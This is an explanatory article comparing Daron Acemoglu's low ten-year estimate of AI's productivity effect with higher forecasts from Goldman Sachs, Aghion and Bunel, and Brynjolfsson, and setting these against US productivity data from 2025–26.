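# Daron Acemoglu's low estimate of AI's effect on growth and the economists who expect more

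## How Acemoglu reaches 0.66 percent in ten years

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, expects AI to add little to economic growth in the near term. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he calculated that AI would raise total factor productivity in the United States by no more than 0.66% over ten years. Goldman Sachs had forecast a 7% rise in global GDP, and some economists who model machines able to do nearly all human work expect far more than that.

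Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces in a year. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital (equipment, buildings and software) combined. If a bakery buys a second oven and the same bakers make more bread in the same hours, labour productivity rises, but TFP may not, because the extra bread came from extra equipment. If the bakers make more bread in the same hours with the same oven, both rise.

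It also matters whether a forecast concerns the level of GDP or its growth rate. An economy that gains 1% once is 1% larger ten years later and grows at its old pace from then on. An economy that grows one percentage point faster every year is about 10% larger after ten years, and the gap keeps widening. Acemoglu's 0.66% is a total for the whole decade, or about 0.064% a year. For comparison, US productivity has grown by about 2% a year since 1947 and GDP by about 3%, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*

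### The task model

Acemoglu uses a model he built in earlier papers with the economist Pascual Restrepo. In the model, producing anything takes a series of tasks, such as answering a customer's question or checking an invoice. Either people or capital can do a task, and each has a comparative advantage in some tasks. Automation enlarges the set of tasks that capital does.

In this model AI can raise productivity in four ways. It can automate a task, as when software sorts documents that a clerk used to sort. It can help people with tasks they still do, which Acemoglu calls task complementarity, by giving them better information or by taking over part of the job so they can specialise in the rest. It can improve the machines in tasks that firms have already automated, as when a security program catches more intrusions. And it can make new tasks possible, such as new kinds of work or products.

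Acemoglu's 0.66% includes only the gains from automating tasks and from helping workers with their existing tasks. He leaves out improvements to machines in tasks that are already automated because generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, mostly affects different work from what robots and older software affected. He also leaves out AI's effect on scientific discovery because he thinks large advances there are unlikely within ten years.

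New tasks are a more serious omission. Acemoglu grants that they could raise productivity more than cost savings do, but he finds them hard to quantify and doubts that AI research is currently aimed at creating them for workers. He adds that some would do harm, such as deepfakes, manipulative advertising and AI-powered computer attacks. His one attempt at a figure, which he calls very speculative, uses a study of social media by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues. They found that people would pay to use Instagram and TikTok while others use them, but would prefer that nobody did. Acemoglu takes their estimates to imply $53 of revenue per user each month and a welfare loss worth $19. At that ratio, new AI services of the same kind could add 2% to GDP while leaving people 0.72% worse off.

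So "no more than 0.66%" is a ceiling only on the gains from AI making existing work cheaper.

### Hulten's theorem

To get from single tasks to the whole economy, Acemoglu uses a version of Hulten's theorem, a result by the economist Charles Hulten. A small productivity gain in one activity raises total productivity by the gain multiplied by that activity's share of GDP. Suppose bookkeeping makes up 5% of GDP and AI lowers its cost by 20%. The economy can do the same bookkeeping as before and has 1% of its resources left over for other things, so TFP rises by 1%. Gains in several activities add up:

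rise in TFP ≈ s₁π₁ + s₂π₂ + … = S × π̄

Here s₁ is the share of GDP that goes to the first affected task and π₁ is the cost saving on that task, and so on for the others. S is the total GDP share of all affected tasks, and π̄ is their average cost saving.

The formula is exact only for small changes, because a large fall in the cost of an activity also changes how much of it people buy. Within that limit, even a very large saving in a small part of the economy has only a small effect on the total.

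Acemoglu must still estimate the share of tasks that AI will affect within ten years and the average saving in those tasks. He writes that it is "impossible to have accurate estimates" of either, and he presents what follows as a back-of-the-envelope exercise.

### Which tasks AI will affect

Acemoglu starts from a study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, researchers at OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania. They had the language model GPT-4 classify all 19,265 tasks and 2,087 broader work activities in O*NET, a US database of occupations, by how far AI could do them. One of their measures covers only what language models could do at the time. Acemoglu uses a wider one, which also allows for software that developers might build on top of language models and for computer vision (AI that interprets images).

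This measure grades each task by the share of its activities that AI could take over, as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. Acemoglu chose to count a task as exposed only if its grade is above 50%, so a task in which AI could do half the work adds nothing to the exposed share. He then groups the tasks into occupations and weights each occupation by its total pay in 2019–22. The exposed share comes to 20% of US pay, and he treats it as 20% of GDP.

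Exposure means only that AI could do the work. A firm will use it only if it pays. For that Acemoglu turns to Maja Svanberg and colleagues, who estimated the costs and benefits of automating tasks with computer vision. Their base estimate is that firms could profitably automate 23% of the exposed vision tasks within ten years; for the rest, the costs would exceed the benefits. Acemoglu applies the 23% to every exposed task, whether or not it has anything to do with images:

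20% × 23% = 4.6% of the economy's tasks

The weakest step in the calculation is extending the figure beyond computer vision. Acemoglu writes in a footnote that this is "not an innocuous step", because Svanberg and colleagues studied automation by vision systems, while the 20% also includes help for workers and many tasks without images. He had no other source for the rest. The true share could well be higher for language models, since a firm can use one ready-made chatbot for many tasks without building a separate system for each.

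The 23% also leaves out future falls in the price of computing. Svanberg and colleagues made further projections in which computing costs drop by 22% a year. Acemoglu left these out of his main estimate, arguing that other inputs keep the cost of using AI from falling as much as the price of chips.

If all exposed tasks were profitable to do with AI, instead of 23% of them, and the rest of the calculation stayed the same, the result would be 2.9% instead of 0.66%. That is more than four times as much, but still well below 7%.

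### How much AI saves on each task

Acemoglu bases the cost saving on two experiments. In one, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang recruited people online from a range of white-collar occupations and gave them writing tasks, such as press releases and brief reports, designed to take 20 to 30 minutes. Only one of two groups could use ChatGPT 3.5. That group finished 40% faster on average, and evaluators scored its work 18% higher.

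Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a customer-service company that gave some staff, but not others, a custom AI tool that suggested text they could paste into their replies. Staff with the tool resolved customers' problems about 14% faster on average. Customers rated the quality slightly lower, though the difference was not statistically significant. Nearly all the gain went to less skilled staff, and the most skilled fifth did not improve.

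Acemoglu ignores the quality scores, treats the gain in speed as a saving in labour cost, and averages 40% and 14% to get 27%. Because these two figures are so far apart, the average is rough and the choice of studies matters.

Acemoglu left out a third study, in which Sida Peng and colleagues asked freelance programmers to write a simple web server in JavaScript. Those with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, finished 55.8% faster. He argues that the assignment was unusually well defined and that Copilot had been trained extensively on that sort of code, so the result is weak evidence about other occupations. His argument is reasonable for the economy as a whole, where few jobs resemble writing standard code. Including the study would raise the average saving to about 37%.

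A saving of 27% on labour is not a saving of 27% on the task. The customer-service company still pays for its offices and computers. Acemoglu therefore scales the figure down by labour's share of costs in the industries where AI is likely to matter, a share that MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator built on his formula, lists as 53.5%. That gives an overall saving of 14.4%, and the sum is complete:

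4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66%

Acemoglu also tried more generous inputs. Adding the Copilot study, or allowing for cheaper computing, lifts the total to around 0.9%.

Under this formula, better AI alone would not justify the larger forecasts. If AI did the affected 4.6% of tasks for free, TFP would rise by about 4.6%. Anyone who expects more has to believe either that AI will profitably do a much larger share of the economy's tasks or that the big gains will come from effects the formula leaves out.

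### Easy and hard tasks

Acemoglu thinks that even 0.66% may be too high, because the experiments tested AI on work that suits it. He calls a task easy to learn when success has a clear measure and does not depend much on circumstances. *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of an earlier draft of his article, gives boiling an egg and writing a computer subroutine as examples. Finding the cause of a persistent cough is hard to learn, because the right answer depends on the patient and there is often no objective record of success to learn from. AI then has to learn mostly from what people do in similar cases.

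Acemoglu estimates that at most 73% of the exposed tasks are easy, and he assumes that AI saves a quarter as much on hard tasks as on easy ones. This reduces the average saving to 73% + (27% × ¼), or about 80%, of its earlier value, and the ten-year gain in TFP from 0.66% to 0.53%.

He calls these assumptions speculative, and no measurement supports the quarter in particular. But changing it has little effect on the total, which is low because of the 4.6%. If AI saved nothing on hard tasks, the total would still be about 0.48%. If AI has become as good at hard tasks as at easy ones, the adjustment is unnecessary and the total returns to 0.66%.

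### From TFP to GDP

GDP should rise by more than TFP, because firms that become more productive also invest more. Acemoglu first assumes that the capital stock grows in proportion to TFP, because he thinks the firms that use generative AI, unlike those that design and train the models, don't need to invest huge amounts. GDP is then 0.93% to 1.16% higher after ten years. If investment instead responds as it did to earlier automation technologies, the upper bound is 1.4% to 1.56%. After adjusting for hard tasks, he puts the upper bound for GDP at 0.90%.

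A gain of 0.93% to 1.56% over a decade equals about four to six months of growth at the long-run US rate of 3% a year. Acemoglu also cautions against treating the part that comes from investment as a benefit, because people give up consumption to pay for new equipment. This part therefore raises GDP by more than it raises welfare.

### Where Acemoglu stands in 2026

Acemoglu has largely kept to the estimate in public. In a June interview for Fortune, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, Lichtenberg (2026) gives his forecast as a TFP gain of roughly 0.55% over a decade, with about 5% of tasks profitably automated and GDP 1% or 1.5% higher. The 0.55% probably comes from the draft that Economic Policy summarised, not from a new calculation. That draft had a main estimate of 0.71%, or 0.55% after the adjustment for hard tasks, and Acemoglu lowered both figures before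 publication.

In the same interview, Acemoglu said that really large gains from automation would require something close to artificial general intelligence, AI that can do essentially everything people can do. He is sceptical that it is near. Two months earlier, he had rejected predictions by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI that widespread automation would arrive within a few years (Hemmadi, 2026, *Any ‘huge productivity boom’ from AI will take longer than tech expects*).

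The clearest revision came on 15 July 2026, when the economist Tyler Cowen asked Acemoglu on a podcast whether he wanted to change his numbers. In Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite (Ep. 286)* (2026), Acemoglu replied that he would revise them up "a little bit, but not radically", and would keep the method. He said the models had advanced faster than he expected in 2023 and 2024, but the applications that ordinary firms need to use them had developed "pretty sluggishly". He had made a similar concession about the models to the Washington Post, in remarks quoted by MIT News. He saw "an acceleration" around the turn of 2026, with AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step work on their own, much better at coding and simple cognitive tasks.

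He also said he would change his mind if agents made applications so easy to build that small and medium-sized firms could buy them off the shelf within two or three years, which he said would be "a game-changer". He still expects the process to be somewhat slow. In his calculation, this doubt concerns the 23%, the share of exposed tasks where using AI is profitable, more than the saving on each task.

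Cowen then suggested that AI might add half a percentage point to productivity growth, as he said information technology did in 1995–98. Over ten years, that would add up to about 5%, more than seven times Acemoglu's 0.66%. Acemoglu replied that he wished it were so. He said the boom of the late 1990s followed some twenty years of investment, and that productivity growth from about 1980 to 2008 was not especially fast overall. He expects 2024 to 2034 to be similar, with one or two years of very rapid growth in an otherwise unremarkable decade. One or two years of strong productivity growth would therefore be about as consistent with his forecast as with his critics' forecasts.

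## Goldman Sachs and others who use the same method with larger inputs

Economists at Goldman Sachs also start from a list of tasks and estimate how much work AI could save, but they expect far more from it than Acemoglu does. The size of the gap depends on which Goldman figure one uses. The bank has published several, for different quantities and dates, and they are easy to confuse.

The estimate comes from *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, which Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues published in March 2023. They judged that generative AI could do 13 of the 39 kinds of work activity in O*NET, such as processing information and scheduling. Acemoglu's exposure figure is based on the same database. They assumed AI could do these activities up to level 4 on O*NET's seven-point scale of difficulty, which is roughly as hard as working out the interest cost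 of financing a new building. They left out jobs with a lot of outdoor or physical work. On these assumptions, AI could do a quarter of all work in the United States.

Next they assumed that AI would replace workers in jobs where it could do at least half the work, which make up 7% of US employment. In their scenario, another 63% of workers keep their jobs and get more done, and 30% see little change. Most of the replaced workers find new jobs that are only slightly less productive. Adding up these effects, Hatzius and colleagues estimated that labour productivity would grow about 1.5 percentage points a year faster for ten years. When they assumed less or more capable AI, or slower adoption, the estimate ranged from 0.3 to 2.9 points.

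Most of the 1.5 points comes from workers who keep their jobs. When Hatzius and colleagues assumed that AI would replace nobody, they still got about 1.2 points. They estimated these workers' gains from studies of firms that had adopted earlier kinds of AI, where output per worker generally grew 2 to 3 points a year faster. Those studies are weak evidence for so much of the total, because firms that take up a new technology early may be better run to begin with. Hatzius and colleagues also say that results for older AI are hard to extend to generative AI.

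### Which Goldman figure to set beside Acemoglu's

| Goldman's figure | What it measures | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | Level of world GDP | After ten years of widespread adoption |
| 1.5 points a year | Growth of US labour productivity | For ten years, from when about half of businesses use AI |
| 15% | Level of US labour productivity and GDP | At the end of those ten years |
| 9.2% | Level of US TFP | After full adoption |
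| 6.1% | Level of US GDP | By 2034 |
| 0.4 points | Addition to US GDP growth, after offsets | In 2034 |

The 15% is 1.5 points a year for ten years. Goldman multiplies it by labour's share of output, 62%, to get a TFP gain of about 9.2%. The other 6 points come from capital deepening, the extra equipment firms buy as their workers become more productive.

Hatzius and colleagues do not explain why they expected world GDP to rise by only 7%. They expected global productivity to grow 1.4 points a year faster, which over ten years would also come to about 15%. A later Goldman Sachs article does give "as much as 15%" for the world, before offsets.

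None of the figures for widespread adoption is dated. Hatzius and colleagues noted that the electric motor and the personal computer each lifted productivity only about 20 years after their invention, once roughly half of US businesses had them. They start their ten years for AI at the same level of adoption, while Acemoglu starts his now. His 0.66% and Goldman's 9.2% are therefore both TFP figures but cover different decades.

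The 6.1% estimate is for a specific date, and it is the fairest match for Acemoglu's estimate that GDP will be 0.9% higher after ten years. It builds on Goldman's October 2023 forecast revision. According to Advisor Perspectives' *Goldman Lifts US, Global Long-Term Growth Forecasts on AI Boost* (2023), Goldman then expected AI to add 0.1 points to US growth in 2027, rising to 0.4 points in 2034. If the boost climbed evenly between those years, it would total only about 2%. But the forecast already subtracts the other investment that AI investment replaces and the slowdown in productivity growth that Goldman thinks would have happened without AI. Adding these back gives the 6.1%.

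On this comparison, Goldman expects a gain about seven times as large as Acemoglu does. Comparing 9.2% with 0.53%, Acemoglu's TFP figure after his adjustment for hard tasks, makes the ratio look like seventeen. If TFP accounts for 62% of the gain in 2034, as it does at full adoption, Goldman's TFP figure for that year would be about 3.8%.

Goldman's view appears to have changed little since then. The closest thing to a new estimate in 2026 is a baseline forecast, reported by Fortune (2026) in March, that AI will eventually displace 6% to 7% of workers, or about 11 million jobs, which is close to the 7% estimated in 2023. Goldman Sachs' *What Is the US Economy's Potential Growth Rate?* (2025) forecast that the US economy's potential growth would average 2.1% a year up to 2029 and speed up early in the next decade as AI adds more. Goldman Sachs' *Understanding the Macro Impact of AI* (2026),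 a September conversation with its chief economist Jan Hatzius, presents AI as a shift that will take several decades.

### How Briggs accounts for the gap

Joseph Briggs, one of the economists behind the 2023 estimate, compared it with Acemoglu's in June 2024, in a Goldman report by Nathan and Grimberg, *Gen AI* (2024). He started from Acemoglu's 0.53% and replaced one assumption after another with Goldman's:

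| Step | TFP |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu's estimate | 0.5% |
| AI can do 25% of tasks, instead of 19.9% | +0.3 points |
| AI does all of these tasks, instead of the 23% where it pays | +4.3 points |
| Larger cost savings | +0.9 points |
| More output from workers who keep their jobs | +0.8 points |
| New jobs for displaced workers, and new tasks | +2.4 points |
| Goldman's estimate | 9.2% |

The number of tasks, together with new jobs and new tasks, accounts for just over 80% of the gap. The inputs multiply one another, so each one's contribution to the gap depends on the order in which Briggs changes them. He averaged the results from two orders. Changing only the share of tasks in Acemoglu's formula to Goldman's 25% gives 25% × 14.4%, or 3.6%.

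Nearly half the gap, the 4.3 points, comes from whether it will pay to use AI on the tasks it can do. The two economists disagree less about this than their totals suggest. Briggs writes that he is "very sympathetic" to the argument that many of these tasks are not worth automating today, and accepts that they may not become so within ten years. He expects automating them to pay eventually because it could save several thousand dollars per worker per year, new technologies usually get cheaper fast, and AI applications cost little to run once built. Acemoglu, interviewed in the same report, said that the forecasts seemed to differ more over timing than over what the technology could ultimately do.

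The 2.4 points are less well supported. Briggs says that Acemoglu ignores the gains when displaced workers move to other jobs, but Hulten's theorem already counts the labour that AI saves as free for other work. Goldman differs by assuming a much bigger saving. If AI takes over a person's whole job and the person then produces almost as much somewhere else, the economy gains nearly all of that person's output, whereas Acemoglu's formula would count a labour saving of 27%. Goldman's assumption may be right for jobs AI can do from start to finish, but it is a claim about cost savings, and Briggs's chart does not separate its effect from the gain due to new tasks.

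### Aghion and Bunel's inputs

Philippe Aghion, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, and Simon Bunel of the Banque de France kept Acemoglu's formula and changed only the numbers. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, arrive at a TFP gain about ten times as large. The MIT Stone Center sets the two calculations side by side:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks, as a share of GDP | 20% | 60% |
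| Share of exposed tasks where AI pays | 23% | 50% |
| Saving on labour | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% |
| All four multiplied: TFP gain in ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

No single input is more than three times Acemoglu's, but together they multiply to a factor of ten.

The 60% figure affects the result most and has the least evidence behind it. It comes from Carlo Pizzinelli and colleagues, who looked at the abilities jobs require rather than the tasks they involve. Aghion and Bunel admit that it is not a share of GDP, but assume that the GDP share is similar. They also cite two task-based studies that find 18.5% and 19.9%, almost exactly Acemoglu's figure. If they used 20% instead of 60% and kept their other inputs unchanged, the gain would be 2.3%.

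Aghion and Bunel have a better case for their 50%. It comes from a projection that Acemoglu left out of his main estimate. The projection assumes that computing costs fall by 22% a year, the recent rate in another study they cite. They point out that keeping the share at 23% for ten years means assuming that AI gets no cheaper to use. The true share probably lies between 23% and 50%. It would reach about 80% if computing costs halved every year, though Aghion and Bunel doubt that better chips would cut costs that much.

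The 40% figure is an average over three experiments, including the one on programmers that Acemoglu dropped. For customer service, Aghion and Bunel use a gain of 25%, which they say staff reached after a few months with the tool, while Acemoglu uses the 14% average. The later figure of 25% is more sensible for a ten-year forecast. Aghion and Bunel took their labour share of 57% from Acemoglu, probably from the draft he later revised, so it is hardly a disagreement.

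Aghion and Bunel get 0.07 points a year when they use the lowest value they found for every input and 1.24 when they use the highest. Their main estimate is 0.68. With the published evidence available in 2024, the same formula could therefore support Acemoglu's answer or one nearly twenty times as large.

They compared their estimate with earlier technology booms. Annual labour productivity growth rose by 0.8 percentage points in the US during the computer boom that began in the mid-1990s, and by 1.3 points in Europe when electricity spread in the 1920s. A similar rise from AI would exceed their task-based estimate, though part of the difference arises because labour productivity growth includes capital deepening and TFP growth does not. The comparison also depends on AI being comparable to computers and electricity, which is much of what Acemoglu disputes.

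Anthropic has made an estimate of the same type from records of how people use its AI model, Claude. *AI Economics* (2026), a blog post that compares this estimate with Acemoglu's, reports a result of 0.7 to 1.8 points a year. People choose to use Claude where they expect it to help, so the savings in these records are likely to be larger than those on the average exposed task.

### New tasks, good and bad

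To argue for counting new tasks, Briggs cites the MIT economist David Autor and colleagues, who found in census data that 60% of US workers are in occupations that did not exist in 1940. They estimate that new occupations created by technology account for more than 85% of employment growth since then. Information technology created jobs for web designers and digital marketers, and the income it generated raised demand for workers in health care and restaurants. Briggs considers these effects the main way technology has made economies grow.

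Allison Nathan, who interviewed Acemoglu for the Goldman report, asked him about Autor's finding. He answered that this effect of technology is "not a law of nature" and depends on which technologies people invent and how they use them. He hopes for AI tools that help scientists think up and test new materials, so that the scientists can specialise further, but he sees no guarantee that companies will build these tools.

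Autor's 60% is a weaker argument for Goldman's forecast than it looks. It covers about 80 years, against Acemoglu's ten, and a count of jobs is a poor guide to how much output the new occupations added. Goldman's own 2023 report also contains evidence for the other side. Hatzius and colleagues reproduce Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's finding that new roles for workers appeared about as fast as automation removed old ones before 1980, but that automation has been faster since. Still, none of this justifies counting useful new tasks as zero, as Acemoglu does in his total. He has no estimate of their effect, and Briggs's chart gives only a combined figure.

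Acemoglu gives a number for new tasks only when they are harmful. In his speculative example, based on social media, new AI services add 2% to GDP and lower welfare by 0.72%. The example is a good reason not to treat GDP as a measure of how well off people are. But as a forecast of GDP, it supports his critics, since 2% is more than double the 0.9% he expects from everything else.

The writer Maxwell Tabarrok makes the broadest criticism of Acemoglu's omissions. In *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, he objects that Acemoglu models harmful new tasks but no useful ones, and gives no reason to expect AI services to resemble social media. He criticizes Acemoglu more harshly for leaving out gains from better machines in work that is already automated. He argues that the second industrial revolution consisted mostly of such gains, as electricity, machine tools and cheap steel improved processes that machines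 already carried out, and that the US economy grew faster than ever. Acemoglu addresses these gains in one sentence, saying that generative AI affects different tasks from earlier automation. Tabarrok answers that the transformer, the design underlying chatbots, also helps to train robots, steer driverless cars and detect credit card fraud.

Tabarrok is right that a single sentence is too little for a channel this important, and that the title *The simple macroeconomics of AI* is broader than the calculation. He says it would be a pretty good paper under a narrower title. But he has no figure for the missing channels either, and we can't infer from a large effect in the second industrial revolution how large a similar effect to expect by 2034.

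### Whether 4.6% of tasks is still believable

Tabarrok also objected that Acemoglu assumed results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would hold for ten years. He asked how many 2018 estimates would have listed graphic design and creative writing among the tasks exposed to AI. In his 2024 interview with Nathan, Acemoglu doubted that more data and computing power would improve the models as fast as the industry believed.

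Events have gone against Acemoglu on this point. One of the clearest measures is the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety developed with Scale Labs. It tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects, worth $144,000 in all, in fields such as architecture, video, audio and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work. An agent's score is the share of projects where its work is at least as good (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*).

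The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025 on whole freelance projects that clients had paid for. By mid-2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, more than a sixfold rise in about eight months.

This doesn't mean that AI could do 16% of the economy's work, or even of remote work, because the index samples freelance projects done on a computer and nobody has weighted them to match the economy. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that AI can do a digital profession from end to end. The index can also understate AI's usefulness, because a project that is nine-tenths finished counts as a failure even though a freelancer might gladly finish it. Acemoglu's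 4.6%, by contrast, includes tasks where AI only helps.

The results make Acemoglu's figure of 20% for exposed tasks look too low, but raising that input alone would not bring his estimate near those of his critics. Even if every task were exposed and AI paid for itself in 23% of them, TFP would rise by only 3.3% at his cost saving, about half of Aghion and Bunel's figure. A larger gain would require AI to pay for itself in more than 23% of exposed tasks or to save more in each one.

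Better AI raises that share only indirectly, because someone has to check the work. The average project in the index is worth $600. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI attempt costs $20 and a competent person charges $150 to judge the result. If the result is no good, the client still has to pay a freelancer the full $600. At a success rate of 16.1%, trying AI first loses the client an average of $73 per project. At 40%, it would save $70, or about 12% of the price. With these numbers, trying AI first breaks even at a success rate of 28%. Better AI would help to reach that rate, and cheaper checking would lower it.

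## Brynjolfsson's case and what the productivity figures show

Firms have to organise many things before they benefit from AI, including how to check its work. Erik Brynjolfsson, the Stanford economist who co-ran the customer-service experiment used in Acemoglu's calculation, thinks this reorganisation delays the gains from AI, and he expects them to be large when they come. He regards AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity. Firms gain little from such a technology if they only add it to the way they already work. They have to redesign their processes, train people and write new software, which takes years.

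Acemoglu uses a formula to calculate how much cheaper AI makes today's tasks. If Brynjolfsson is right, much of the gain will come from firms changing which tasks they do, and the formula won't count that gain. Brynjolfsson also expects AI to speed up discovery, which Acemoglu leaves out.

### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, argue that official statistics get the timing of productivity growth wrong. National accounts count a new machine as investment but mostly miss the value of a redesigned process or a retrained workforce. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make goods worth $100,000 a year. It moves ten of them off production for a year to rebuild its processes around AI, and their work is worth $1 million to the firm. If the accounts miss that $1 million, they show output falling by 10%, even though the firm created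 as much value as before.

| | Before | Year of investment | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers making goods | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Workers rebuilding processes | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Output that statisticians count | $10m | $9m | $11m |
| Output including the new processes | $10m | $10m | $11m |

Measured output per worker falls by 10% and then rises by 22%, while true output per worker stays level and then rises by 10%. Part of that 10% comes from the firm's extra $1 million of capital, which statisticians have not counted as an input, so not all of it is TFP growth. Official figures therefore understate productivity growth early on and overstate it later, and a graph of them looks like a J.

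Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the idea to computers. After adding the hidden investment, mostly in software, they estimated that US TFP was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. The published version, *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021), keeps the 2017 figure as its main estimate. By these estimates, the official figures understated TFP growth between the end of 2004 and the end of 2017 by about 0.3 percentage points a year, nearly five times the annual gain Acemoglu expects from AI.

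In a paper written four years before ChatGPT, Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found that AI's effects were "small but growing". The J-curve is also hard to test while it is happening, because weak productivity figures could mean either that firms are investing heavily in ways nobody measures or that the technology is a disappointment.

### The bet with Robert Gordon

Brynjolfsson has bet money on his forecast against Robert Gordon, an economist who is much more pessimistic about technology. Andrew McAfee (2026) gives the terms in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*. Brynjolfsson wins if US labour productivity growth in private nonfarm business averages "over 1.8 percent per year" from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. Gordon pointed out that labour productivity had grown by only 1.1% a year in the 2010s.

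Brynjolfsson is ahead in his bet. US labour productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, according to Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), a report on the official release of 5 November. He will win if it grows by about 1% a year or more from now until the end of 2029.

Winning the bet would not show that Brynjolfsson was right about AI, because the terms don't mention AI. It would not count against Acemoglu either, because he forecasts how much AI will add to productivity, not overall productivity growth.

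### Whether the gains have begun to show

In February 2026 Brynjolfsson wrote in the Financial Times that the productivity take-off was "finally visible". Fortune (2026) sets out his figures. The government had just cut its count of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while GDP seemed to be growing at a 3.7% annual rate in the fourth quarter. More output from fewer workers than expected means higher productivity. Brynjolfsson estimated that productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4% over the previous decade, and concluded that the US was moving from an investment phase into a "harvest phase".

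He was right about the hours. In March the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) lowered its figures for hours worked in every quarter from spring 2024 to autumn 2025 and did not change its output figures, which raised measured productivity. But the 2.7% now looks too high. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released in September, gives 2.1% for 2025 as a whole, or 2.5% from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. Nonfarm business output, the part of GDP that this measure covers, grew at a rate of only 1.3% in the last quarter of 2025.

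| Period | Growth in US labour productivity, per year |
|---|---|
| 1947 to mid-2026 | 2.1% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
| 2024 | 3.0% |
| 2025 | 2.1% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

Productivity growth has clearly picked up since the 2010s, but only to its average since 1947. It was faster in 2024 than in 2025, although more firms were using AI in 2025.

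Low growth in hours worked has causes other than AI. In Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026), Matthew Martin of Oxford Economics attributed it to weak hiring and a labour force that is barely growing. None of the economists quoted in the article mentioned AI.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI's effect on total productivity appears small so far, and that the recent pickup mostly predates generative AI. They still think AI has all the characteristics of a general-purpose technology and will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity.

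In another Federal Reserve note, *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) sorted industries by how exposed they are to AI. Productivity has grown faster in the most exposed group (information, finance, and professional and business services) than in industries such as construction and hotels, but the trends in all the groups have been fairly steady over time. If AI were behind the national pickup, the exposed industries' lead in productivity growth should be widening.

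Brynjolfsson's co-author Daniel Rock told McAfee that the AI now showing up in the statistics is probably the machine learning of the 2010s, and that generative AI is still too new to appear. That would fit a pickup that began before ChatGPT. If Rock is right, we can learn little from the 2025 figures about generative AI, the technology whose effect Acemoglu was estimating, even if we read them in Brynjolfsson's favour.

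The economist Carl Benedikt Frey doubts that productivity growth has picked up much. In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, Frey (2026) cites a San Francisco Fed measure that removes the effect of using workers and machines more intensively when demand is strong. On that measure, productivity grew by 0.2% over a year, while the headline figure for the fourth quarter of 2025 was an annual rate of 1.8%.

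The comparison is less damning than it looks because the two figures measure different things. Frey calls both labour productivity, but his link for the 0.2% leads to the San Francisco Fed's series for TFP, which leaves out gains from extra capital. Companies were buying computers on a huge scale in this period, so one would expect TFP to grow more slowly than output per hour. Acemoglu's forecast is for TFP, however, so the 0.2% is a better test of it than the figures Brynjolfsson uses, although a single year of data can't settle much.

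### How many firms use AI

Estimates of adoption differ widely. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports a Census Bureau survey in which about 18% of US firms were using AI at the end of 2025. Conor Gowder, summarising the same work, adds that over 20% expected to use it in the first half of 2026. Among individuals, about 41% said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for work. The American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, in which 69% of businesses reported using AI.

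Part of the difference depends on whether one counts firms or workers. Most firms are small, and Soto and colleagues find that larger firms generally use AI more, so the 18% of firms that use it probably employ well over 18% of workers. The choice of survey matters for Goldman's forecast, in which ten years of faster growth begin when about half of businesses use AI. Businesses have already reached that level according to the executives' answers, but are still some way from it according to the Census figure.

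The Census figure seems the better guide, because many firms that report using AI don't use it for much. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed US executives for *AI, Productivity, and Work* and describe adoption as widespread but shallow. The productivity gains that executives perceived were larger than the measured gains, which seemed to come mainly from innovation and higher demand, and less from cutting costs. That is awkward for Acemoglu, whose 0.66% estimate counts only cost savings.

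### From faster tasks to more output

Soto and colleagues point out that experiments usually measure performance on a task, such as how fast a programmer writes code, and not what the whole job or firm produces. A large gain on one task can add little to a firm's output if another step in the process limits how much the firm can produce.

Suppose a software team spends 40% of its hours writing code and the rest deciding what to build, reviewing the code and testing it. If AI doubles the speed of writing code, the team saves 20% of its hours and can make 25% more software in the same time. If the team then spends half of the saved hours on extra review of the AI's code, it can make only about 11% more.

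Acemoglu's formula accounts for the hours that AI doesn't affect, because it weights each saving by the task's share of GDP. But it omits the extra work that a faster task creates elsewhere, so on this point even his low estimate could be too high. A firm can recover some of the loss by also reorganising the other steps, which Brynjolfsson would call the investment phase.

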